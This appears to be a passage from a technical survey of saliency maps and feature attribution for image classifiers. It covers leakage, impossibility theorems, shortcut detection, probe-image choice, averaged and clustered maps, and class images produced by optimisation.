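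Leakage is a consequence of how the map depends on the image. In the earlier example of the emoji trigger, a detector that was off passed back no gradient, so an absent feature left no trace in the map. In BlockMNIST, the part of the network that responds to digits in the lower half can still pass back a gradient when the digit is in the upper half. For example, take images of two pixels, where one pixel is 1 for class A or −1 for class B, the other is 0, and the order is random. Two possible classifiers are

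$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h(x) = s(x_1) + s(x_2)$$

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.35)$$

where a positive output means class A. Both classify every image correctly. At the image $(1, 0)$, the gradient of $f$ is $(1, 1)$ and the gradient of $h$ is $(1, 0)$. The map of $f$ is correct about small changes, since brightening the empty pixel would raise the output. It misleads only someone who takes it to show which pixels of this image led to the prediction.

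A leaked score can be informative about the network in general, because it shows that the network responds to digits in both places. But a reader who sees a bright square in the heatmap will probably conclude that the network has learned to recognise squares. In ordinary photographs, where an object can appear almost anywhere, leaked scores could cover much of the background.

### What the leakage theorem proves

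Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about leakage for a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input consists of $d$ blocks:

$$x = [\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d]$$

The label $y$ is 1 or −1, the signal $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1, and each $g_i$ is random noise of length at most 1. The noise level $\eta$ is below $1/(10d)$. The signal is equally likely to be in any of the first $d/2$ blocks and never appears in the rest.

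The theorem concerns networks with one hidden ReLU layer in the limit of infinite width. It uses an earlier result that if gradient descent converges on such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which classifies even its least certain training example by as wide a margin as possible for weights of a given size. Shah and colleagues prove that some max-margin classifier for these data has a loss gradient that is the same nonzero size in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in all the others. This classifier's saliency map separates the blocks that can contain the signal from those that never do, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a given image.

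The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that every training run reaches one, and it doesn't cover deep networks. In an experiment with ten single-pixel blocks and 10,000 hidden units, however, standard training produced equal gradients on all five pixels that could carry the signal.

### Why adversarially trained networks leak less

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, so that it learns to classify them correctly. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the gradient maps of these networks highlighted the digit in BlockMNIST and left the null block dark. On the ordinary datasets, DiffROAR was positive at every $k$ below 100% and rose with the size of the alterations used in training.

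The toy classifiers suggest a reason. If both take five pixels as input and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.35, the limit Shah and colleagues used in their simplified experiment, the attacker can lower $f$ from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which changes the predicted class. But $h$ doesn't respond to changes of up to 0.35 in the empty pixels, so its output stays at or above $1 - 0.35 - 0.35 = 0.30$. A network that resists such attacks must be largely insensitive to small changes in empty places, so its gradients there are small.

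Adversarially trained networks have cleaner saliency maps, but these maps are not a sound way to explain a standard network, because the two kinds of network may use different features. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise to either the object or the background of about 5,000 test photographs and measured the loss of accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNets were more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than standard ones. They also report that saliency maps alone did not reveal the trends they found with noise.

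### Questions that some methods cannot answer

Mathematical results also limit what we can infer from a score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers how the output changes when one feature moves within a fixed range around its current value. Examples include whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output depends on a given watermark pixel at all.

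Their main theorem applies to methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that are both complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The problem appears even in an image with one pixel. If the baseline is 0 and the image is $x = 1$, completeness alone fixes the pixel's score at $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of how $f$ behaves between 0 and 1 or near the image.

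| Function | Score of any complete method | Gradient at $x = 1$ | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | No change |
| $\min(2x, 2 - x)$ | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

Conversely, functions that are identical near the image can have different scores. The function $\lvert x - 0.25\rvert + 0.25$ equals $x$ whenever $x$ is at least 0.25, but its value at the baseline is 0.5, so its score is 0.5, while the score of $x$ is 1. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels.

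Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide between two possible behaviours. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. In the worst case over all models in the class,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

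which random guessing also achieves. The theorem requires a baseline with some weight outside the range in question, and a class of models rich enough to contain the necessary piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

The worst case may be rare, because networks aren't trained to mislead saliency maps. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined random functions of the form $ax^n - x$ and found that, under stated conditions, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting the effect, but so were the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME.

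The image experiment provides limited evidence about features, because it concerns single pixels and a learned feature usually spans many. The gradient's failure is surprising, because results were similar for changes of only 1%. Rounding may have contributed, because even smaller changes sometimes left the computed output unchanged.

There are several ways around the theorem. In a linear model, most methods recover the behaviour correctly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient answers the question reliably if it exists. For larger changes, one can simply run the network on many altered copies of the image. Suppose the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the goal is to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. With $n$ random alterations of one pixel, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity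 of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five alterations give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and is estimated at about 20,000 for ten pixels. Testing whole regions, or a specific suspected pattern, is more practical.

Later theorems concern correlated features, which are common in images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the existence of a Rashomon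 set, so it is directly relevant to comparisons between equally accurate networks.

### The hospital tag and the horse tag

Researchers often want saliency maps to reveal a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Adebayo and colleagues, whose bone-age networks relied on a hospital tag, also used knee X-rays and dog photographs to test whether the maps do this. They planted three kinds of shortcut: the tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

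Maps often marked a visible tag for normal networks too, as with the gradient maps of hand X-rays described earlier. The table shows the average structural similarity between each map and an ideal map that marks only the tag, first for networks that relied on the tag and then for normal networks.

| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
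| Hand X-rays | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For dog photographs, gradient maps of normal networks were closer to the ideal than those of networks that used the tag. Part of the similarity may come from large dark areas shared by the maps, but the small differences make a single map poor evidence that a network relies on the tag. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag on every measure, even when the researchers knew about it. This is unsurprising, because a heatmap can at most mark the background, and the viewer still has to work out that its sharpness matters.

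Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those not told about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a classifier with a shortcut was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without any explanation. The maps may have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the classifier. The medians were the same among those told about possible shortcuts, but this time the difference was not statistically significant. The median was 2 only among informed participants who saw a different kind of explanation, based on named concepts.

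*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But it compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, and someone auditing a single network usually doesn't have a version without it.

In the best-known success, the shortcut was in the inspected images. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and recognised horses accurately. But on some horse photographs, LRP maps marked the horse and rider for the neural network and the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained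 a source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs and had gone unnoticed even though the dataset was widely used.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The edits confirmed the difference that the maps had suggested between the two classifiers, which had similar accuracy.

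This result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' findings. In their test of unknown shortcuts, the inspected images did not contain the tag, so no map could highlight it. Nobody suspected the tag in the horse study either, but it was visible in ordinary horse photographs. It was also small, separate from the horse and easy to name once a map highlighted it. A user therefore doesn't always need to know the shortcut beforehand, but does need to inspect images that contain it.

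People can miss a shortcut even when saliency maps show it. The neural network in the horse study recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make photographs square. The researchers overlooked this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only later by clustering the maps.

### When a highlighted pattern is not a learned shortcut

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark shows that a network has learned to rely on it. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images in the first, on half the images of each class in the second, and on no training images in the third. They then measured the average score in the watermark's area, relative to the whole image, on copies of the same test images with and without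 the watermark.

Networks in the first condition learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image, was 0.92 when the watermark remained informative and 0.79 when it did not. Yet five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study, highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative score, while the training condition explained at most 3%.

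Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend more on visually striking structures in the test image than on what the network has learned. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and the watermark scored much lower when smaller numbers represented brighter pixels.

The maps were not necessarily wrong, though. Networks trained without the watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images, but 0.87 when half the images of each class had it, so the watermark slightly affected their outputs. The study also used absolute scores, which discard the direction of any effect. It clearly shows that a highlighted watermark is not enough to infer a learned shortcut. The evidence for the horse-tag finding is stronger because the researchers also removed and inserted the tag.

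A network may also use a pattern that has no association with the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a simple example in which the inputs are related to the label $Y$ by

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

and $X_2$ is independent of $Y$. The best linear model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly. Its gradient is $(1, 1)$, so $X_2$ looks as important as $X_1$, even though $X_2$ alone reveals nothing about the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In photographs, the lighting could be one if the network uses the background to correct the apparent colour of a bird.

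Haufe and colleagues argue that attribution methods are unreliable for most of their common purposes because they assign importance to suppressors. The objection is strong if the goal is to learn which patterns predict the class in the world. If the goal is to learn which inputs the network uses, a high score for $X_2$ is correct, because setting it to zero would spoil the calculation. But that score doesn't show that the network treats bright backgrounds as evidence for a particular bird. Removing pixels doesn't settle this either, because performance drops whether the pixels carried evidence or helped to correct for something else.

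### Ground-truth benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks differ mainly in how they determine which region a saliency map should highlight. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and takes the shape as the correct region. A network therefore can't use the background to predict the class, as it might use sky to predict birds. The benchmark still assumes that a trained network uses the whole shape, though a corner might be enough to identify a square.

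Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead define the correct score by intervening on the image. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made of parts such as beaks and wings. The true importance of part $S_j$ is the change in the output when the part is removed:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Because the birds are artificial, removing a wing doesn't leave an unnatural hole. They extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, tested nine widely used methods, and report "significant limitations in current techniques". Like occlusion, their definition of importance handles redundant evidence poorly. If either of two parts is sufficient on its own, both have a true importance of zero, and a method that credited both would score badly.

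*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that ground truth derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because a trained model may solve the task in an unexpected way. A handcrafted model's construction determines the correct scores, but a saliency method that succeeds on such a model may not succeed on a large trained network.

Researchers still have no standard way to score saliency maps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen attribution methods on nine metrics and notes that metrics of how well a map locates an object do not show whether the highlighted pixels drive the logit. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, scores based on removing pixels depend on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them and which class's confidence is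 measured.

These benchmarks have not shown any attribution method to be reliable in general. Haufe and colleagues report that newer methods designed to ignore suppressors have done better in some tests, but they caution that a benchmark can only partially validate a method because it can't cover every real setting. One clear failure on a benchmark, however, is enough to rule out a claim that a method is reliable in general.

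For a particular architecture and dataset, a small test with a planted pattern is likely to be more informative than a published ranking. Such a test can combine the controls from Shah and colleagues and Clark and colleagues. A tester pastes a pattern into images at varying positions and trains two networks, one on images where the pattern predicts the class and one on images where it appears equally often in every class. The tester then computes saliency maps for both networks on the same images. If the pattern is equally bright in both sets of maps, its brightness alone can't show that a network has learned to associate it with a class.

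## Choosing the images and summarising over them

A saliency map describes a network's behaviour on a single image, so a claim about the whole network needs more than one map. A researcher can compute maps for many images and summarise them, or let an algorithm build a picture of what the network associates with a class. Either way, the result depends partly on choices unrelated to the network. The first is which images to compute maps for, called the probe images.

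### Which images to use

Different probe images can produce different explanations of the same network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Their explanations used named concepts, such as "bed" or "sky", rather than saliency maps. One of their methods labels a neuron with a concept that strongly activates it. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets, and one neuron was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k but "horse" with Pascal. The researchers suspect that the datasets' contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

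Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the training data. This is good advice for describing how a network behaves in ordinary use, but less helpful for finding out which of two features the network relies on, because the two may nearly always occur together in the training data.

Another drawback of using training images is that the network may have memorised some of them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on small datasets that contained a shortcut. In one dataset, the label depended on the brightness of a small red square, but the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of images. The network classified all 800 training images correctly, including the 16 exceptions. On new images, its accuracy was 1.8% for the worst of the four combinations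 of square and background brightness. A saliency map of a memorised exception might therefore mark details that the network uses only for that image.

Using held-out images from the same source avoids the effects of memorisation, but these images contain the same correlations as the training images. In this dataset, only 4 of the 200 validation images lacked the correlation. Images from a different source, such as another hospital, may also lack it, but they usually differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the maps.

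The most informative images for choosing between two known candidate features are those that contain one without the other. Delzer and Bender tested the red-square network on 400 images of each of the four combinations of bright or dark square and bright or dark background. With photographs, one can paste birds onto new backgrounds. But this approach covers only features that someone has thought of, and the editing may leave traces that the network responds to.

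To test whether a network uses a particular feature, it is best to probe it with two versions of each image, one with the feature and one without. Images with the feature are necessary but can mislead on their own. In the hospital-tag study by Adebayo and colleagues, adding the tag made the gradient maps from tag-reliant and normal networks more alike, presumably because both kinds of network responded to the tag. The maps' structural similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.51 for hand X-rays, from 0.32 to 0.46 for knee X-rays and from 0.42 to 0.59 for dog photographs.

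A small sample of images can miss a rare feature. If a feature affects the output in 1% of images, the chance that $n$ random images include none of those images is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 images and 5% for 300.

### The mean map

The simplest summary is the average of the maps, pixel by pixel:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)$$

Consider again the network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of a bird's head and $x_2$ that of its wing, and the network that computes only $x_1$. On a single image, their gradients are either identical or at right angles. The cosine similarity of their mean gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) can take any value in between, depending on the images:

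| Share of images with the brighter head | Mean gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | Mean gradient of $x_1$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $(0.1, 0.9)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.11 |
| 50% | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.71 |
| 90% | $(0.9, 0.1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.99 |

The networks are the same in every row, but a researcher using the first set of images would probably conclude that they rely on different features, and one using the last set would probably conclude that they rely on the same feature.

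Balancing each feature separately doesn't solve this problem. For example, one set might contain the images $(1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, and another $(0, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. In both sets, the head and the wing each take the values 0, 1 and 2 once. But the head is brighter in two images of the first set and only one of the second, so the cosine similarity is 0.89 for the first and 0.45 for the second. *Do not explain without context* (2021) describes a similar effect outside image classification. Plots of how one model's output depends on each variable looked quite different for two datasets, even though every variable had nearly identical distributions in both.

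A better solution is to report a separate mean for each group of images. In the bird example, the similarity is 1 when the head is brighter and 0 when the wing is brighter, whatever the size of each group. Reporting separate means requires knowing which groups to form, which is easy with constructed images but often impossible with ordinary photographs.

Another problem with the mean map is that objects appear in different positions in different images. Lapuschkin and colleagues' network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average of the heatmaps was brightest in the centre of the image. Averaging can even make opposite strategies look the same. Suppose one network uses only a bird's head and another only its tail, and that half the birds face left and half face right. The two networks' maps of any one photograph don't overlap, but both mean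 maps have two equally bright spots, one on each side, so their cosine similarity is 1.

Signed scores can also cancel when averaged across images. If an edge detector with weights 1 and −1 responds at a different position in each image, the mean map is close to zero nearly everywhere. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation but discards the direction of the effect.

Averaging by pixel therefore makes most sense when each position always has the same meaning. Decoto and Dayton (2020), in *Deep Learning Enabled Uncorrelated Space Observation Association*, trained a network to judge whether two telescope observations show the same satellite. They arranged its 416 input values in a fixed grid, so each cell always referred to the same measurement, and averaged 1,000 maps for matching pairs and 1,000 for non-matching pairs. Individual maps varied a great deal, but some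 inputs stood out in the averages, and these seemed to differ between the two classes.

For ordinary photographs, one can average over a part of the object wherever it appears. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, did this for the ink that doctors draw on skin to mark the site of a biopsy. A separate network found the set of inked pixels $A(x)$ in each photograph, and the researchers computed the mean score inside it:

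$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A(x)|}\sum_{i \in A(x)} g_i(x)$$

They then averaged $m$ over all validation images of each diagnosis. The variance of the ink scores between diagnoses was 0.007 in a network trained on the original data and 0.003 in a network trained on data with the same share of inked images for every diagnosis, but this difference was not statistically significant.

It is unclear why the first network gave ink especially high scores for melanoma. The reason doesn't seem to be that ink was common in melanoma images, since only 58% of them had ink, compared with about 66% of all images. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may resemble dark skin pigment, but they did not test this.

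They also found that the overall size of the scores can differ between networks even when the networks' confidence does not detectably differ, so they advise normalising each network's scores before comparing them. The share of an image's highest-scored pixels that lie on the ink can be compared without normalisation.

### The average outer product of gradients

A mean gradient loses any effect that is positive in some images and negative in others. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, avoids this by multiplying gradients before averaging them. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use it to describe what a network has learned:

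$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^T$$

The table $M$ has one row and one column for each pixel value. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the average product of the gradients for pixels $i$ and $j$. The diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is the average squared gradient for pixel $i$, so positive and negative gradients can't cancel.

For example, let $x_1$ be 1 in half the images and −1 in the other half, where 0 is mid-grey. A network that computes $\lvert x_1\rvert$ responds to any difference from mid-grey. Its gradient is 1 when $x_1$ is bright and −1 when it is dark.

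| Output of the network | Mean gradient for $x_1$ | $M_{11}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the mean gradient, $M$ can distinguish a network that uses $\lvert x_1\rvert$ from one that ignores the pixel. But $M$ can't distinguish $\lvert x_1\rvert$ from $x_1$, although a network that uses $\lvert x_1\rvert$ responds in the same way to bright and dark pixels and one that uses $x_1$ responds in opposite ways. Computing both summaries separates all three cases.

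The entries off the diagonal contain information that an unsigned heatmap lacks. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, a network that uses $p - q$ to detect an edge and one that uses $p + q$ to detect brightness had the same unsigned map. Their matrices are

$$M_{p-q} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{p+q} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The full matrix is often too large to use. A standard colour photograph has 150,528 values, so $M$ has about 23 billion entries. Radhakrishnan and colleagues worked with smaller images and displayed either the diagonal or the top eigenvector, the pattern that accounts for the largest part of the matrix. The diagonal alone can't distinguish $p - q$ from $p + q$.

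The matrix still depends on the choice of images. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, its diagonal contains the share of images in which each input is brighter, and the other entries are zero. Comparing this matrix with the one for $x_1$ gives the same cosine similarities as before, 0.71 for an even mix and 0.99 when the head is brighter in 90% of images. The diagonal blurs moving objects, as the mean map does.

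Radhakrishnan and colleagues have a theoretical reason for treating this matrix as a description of learned features. They propose that training makes the weights $W_1$ of the first layer satisfy

$$W_1^T W_1 \propto M$$

and that a similar relation holds in later layers. The left side comes from the weights alone and the right side from gradients at the training images. The chain rule shows how they are related. If $f(x) = h(W_1 x)$, then $M = W_1^T K\, W_1$, where $K$ is the average outer product of the gradients of $h$. The relation would hold exactly if $K$ were a multiple of the identity matrix.

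In fully connected networks trained on four face-classification tasks, the correlation between the two sides was at least 0.97 in the first layer. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024), the *Science* version of the work, extends the evidence to other kinds of network, including convolutional ones. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) object in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* that the relation is an educated guess without a theoretical basis, so it is unclear when it might fail. This objection matters more for claims about how training works than for summarising gradients, because $M$ is well defined whether or not it resembles the weights.

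The most useful demonstration involved a network that recognised lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of $M$ was bright around the eyes, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues then replaced the lips in all test images with those of one person, which lowered accuracy by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. These results support the summary, although the two replaced regions may not have been equally large. The photographs were also unusually suitable for summarising over, because the faces were aligned so that the eyes were always in about the same place.

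### Grouping the maps into clusters

An average saliency map poorly describes a network that uses different features for different images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the horse-tag study, sorts the maps into groups instead.

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. This makes the comparison faster and less sensitive to the exact position of each pixel.
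3. Measure the similarity between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$. In one version that Delzer and Bender describe, it is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ if one map is among the nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 otherwise.
4. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute the eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $S$.
5. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, starting from the smallest. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
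6. Inspect examples from each cluster and name what their maps have in common.

A small example shows why step 5 works. Four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between pairs. Each map also has a similarity of 1 with itself, so every row of $S$ adds up to 2.1. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0.095, 1 and 1, with two small values before the jump, one for each pair. If the similarity between pairs were 0, both small values would be exactly zero.

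For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four clusters in the maps of the Fisher vector classifier. One cluster marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two marked the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. The tag probably produced two clusters because it ended up in a different place once the maps had the same shape. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of learned features.

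The researchers also discovered through SpRAy that their neural network used padding to recognise aeroplanes. The eigenvalues for that class had large jumps, and one cluster marked the borders of the image, where the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets by using the eigenvectors of the analysis to plot every map as a point in a plane, so that a person can look for groups by eye. Delzer and Bender suggest using attribution scores from a deeper layer when features overlap in the image, as background texture and colour do. These scores may separate the features better, but people can't view them as ordinary heatmaps.

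Clustering is less reliable for rare or complicated features. Delzer and Bender tried to use SpRAy to label images by whether they contained a shortcut, in datasets where some combinations of shortcut and class made up only 1% of the images. For some datasets they found acceptable clusters only after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have obtained the same clusters. SpRAy seems best suited to suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by editing the images.

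### A picture built from many images

Akhtar and Jalwana object to explanations that are valid for only one image, so they propose a single picture for each class. Their algorithm looks for a pattern $\nu$ that can be subtracted from almost any photograph to make the network assign it the chosen class.

1. Start with a black image as $\nu$.
2. Draw 128 sample images, subtract $\nu$ from each and cut off any pixel values outside the valid range.
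3. For each result, compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen class with respect to the pixels, and average these gradients.
4. Combine this average with those of earlier rounds to get a step $v$, in the same way as Adam, a common training algorithm.
5. Try both $\nu + v$ and $\nu - v$, with $v$ scaled to length 1, and keep the direction that moves more of the sample images into the class.
6. If $\nu$ is now longer than 30, shrink it to that length. This discourages solutions that rely on a few extreme pixels. Return to step 2.

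After 650 rounds, a second procedure cleans the picture. It passes $\nu$ through the network, enlarges the activations of the convolutional layers to the size of the image, and suppresses the parts of $\nu$ where the activations are weak. The algorithm then repeats the whole sequence once. One picture takes about 19 minutes for VGG-16 and 14 minutes for ResNet-50 on a powerful graphics card.

Akhtar and Jalwana made ten pictures for each of ten ImageNet classes and tested whether networks recognised the intended class. Their score runs from 0.1 to 1. Pictures made from a network scored 0.99 on that same network, as expected, since the algorithm optimises for this. VGG-16's pictures scored 0.71 on ResNet-50, and ResNet-50's scored 0.69 on VGG-16. The pictures therefore contain patterns that both networks associate with the class. But the networks had to choose among only ten classes, and the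 score doesn't show which patterns they have in common.

The best argument for the method is the earlier result that its pictures contain traces of planted triggers, which maps of clean photographs can't show. But the algorithm could fail on the idealised trigger network described earlier, because an inactive detector would give the search no signal to guide it. The traces suggest that the detectors in the three real networks were partly active on altered photographs, or that the search found the trigger some other way. A stricter test would include untampered networks and have people who don't know the trigger try to find it.

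The picture produced by Akhtar and Jalwana's technique doesn't depend on any single photograph, which is useful, but it still depends on inputs in general. Their claim that the technique "truly liberates model explanation from the input" is therefore too strong. Every round uses sample images, and step 3 computes a mean gradient, so the method can have the same problems as the mean map. For a class whose logit is $\lvert x_1\rvert$, with equal numbers of bright and dark samples, the first mean gradient is zero. Small imbalances in the random sample would then determine whether the picture shows a bright pixel or a dark one. The starting image, the maximum length and the cleaning procedure also affect the result.

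### Class images made by optimisation

The class images of Simonyan and colleagues need no photographs, apart from those used to train the network. While the algorithm adjusts the starting image to raise the logit, a penalty keeps the pixel values small:

$$\max_x\ f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The factor ½ sets the strength of the penalty, and other values are possible. For a linear logit $w \cdot x + b$, the solution is $x = w$, so the image shows exactly what the model has learned. For other networks, the result can depend on where the search starts and on the penalty, as the table shows for the two bird networks. The last row adds a second penalty, $4.5\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which favours smooth images by penalising differences between the two pixels.

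| Start and penalty | Class image for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | Class image for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start at $(0.2, 0.1)$, size penalty | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Start at $(0.1, 0.2)$, size penalty | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Start at $(0.2, 0.1)$, both penalties | $(0.53, 0.47)$ | $(0.53, 0.47)$ |

From the first starting point, the two networks have the same class image, which lacks the wing that $\max(x_1, x_2)$ also uses. With the smoothness penalty, the wing is bright even for the network that ignores it. Real class images look like noise without such penalties, so researchers add them to make the images recognisable. But a recognisable shape may then come partly from the penalty.

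Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether such images are reliable. They call them feature visualisations, a term that also covers images made for a single neuron or channel inside the network. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its images show anything. They modified Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, by adding a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image. If it is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of the correct unit, such as the one for feathers, and otherwise it passes on that of a different unit, such as the one for doughnuts. The class image for "feather" then shows a doughnut, although the network still recognises feathers in photographs. Altering all the class images in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

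The more important experiment used an unaltered network, since few people would tamper with one like this. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that class images and photographs produced in each layer of Inception-V1. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 for photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between a class image and photographs of its class was near 0. For example, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as different from those for an optimised cat as from those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third.

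The researchers conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. The experiment supports this for the early and middle layers, including some that respond to parts of objects. It doesn't show that every pattern in a class image is irrelevant, because the network processes the optimised image and the photographs more similarly near the output. The comparison also covers only one network and one way of making the images.

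Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest output, and those two output values, is not enough to predict the output for any other image better than by always guessing halfway between the two values. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, both bird networks give their highest output, 1, for the image $(1, 0)$ and their lowest, 0, for $(0, 0)$, but for $(0, 1)$ one network outputs 1 and the other 0. The theorem concerns the worst case, so predictions may be better for typical networks, but the two images don't show whether a network is typical.

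They recommend using such images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with other evidence such as real photographs. Anyone comparing two networks should at least use the same penalties for both and repeat the search from several starting points.

### What each summary keeps and loses

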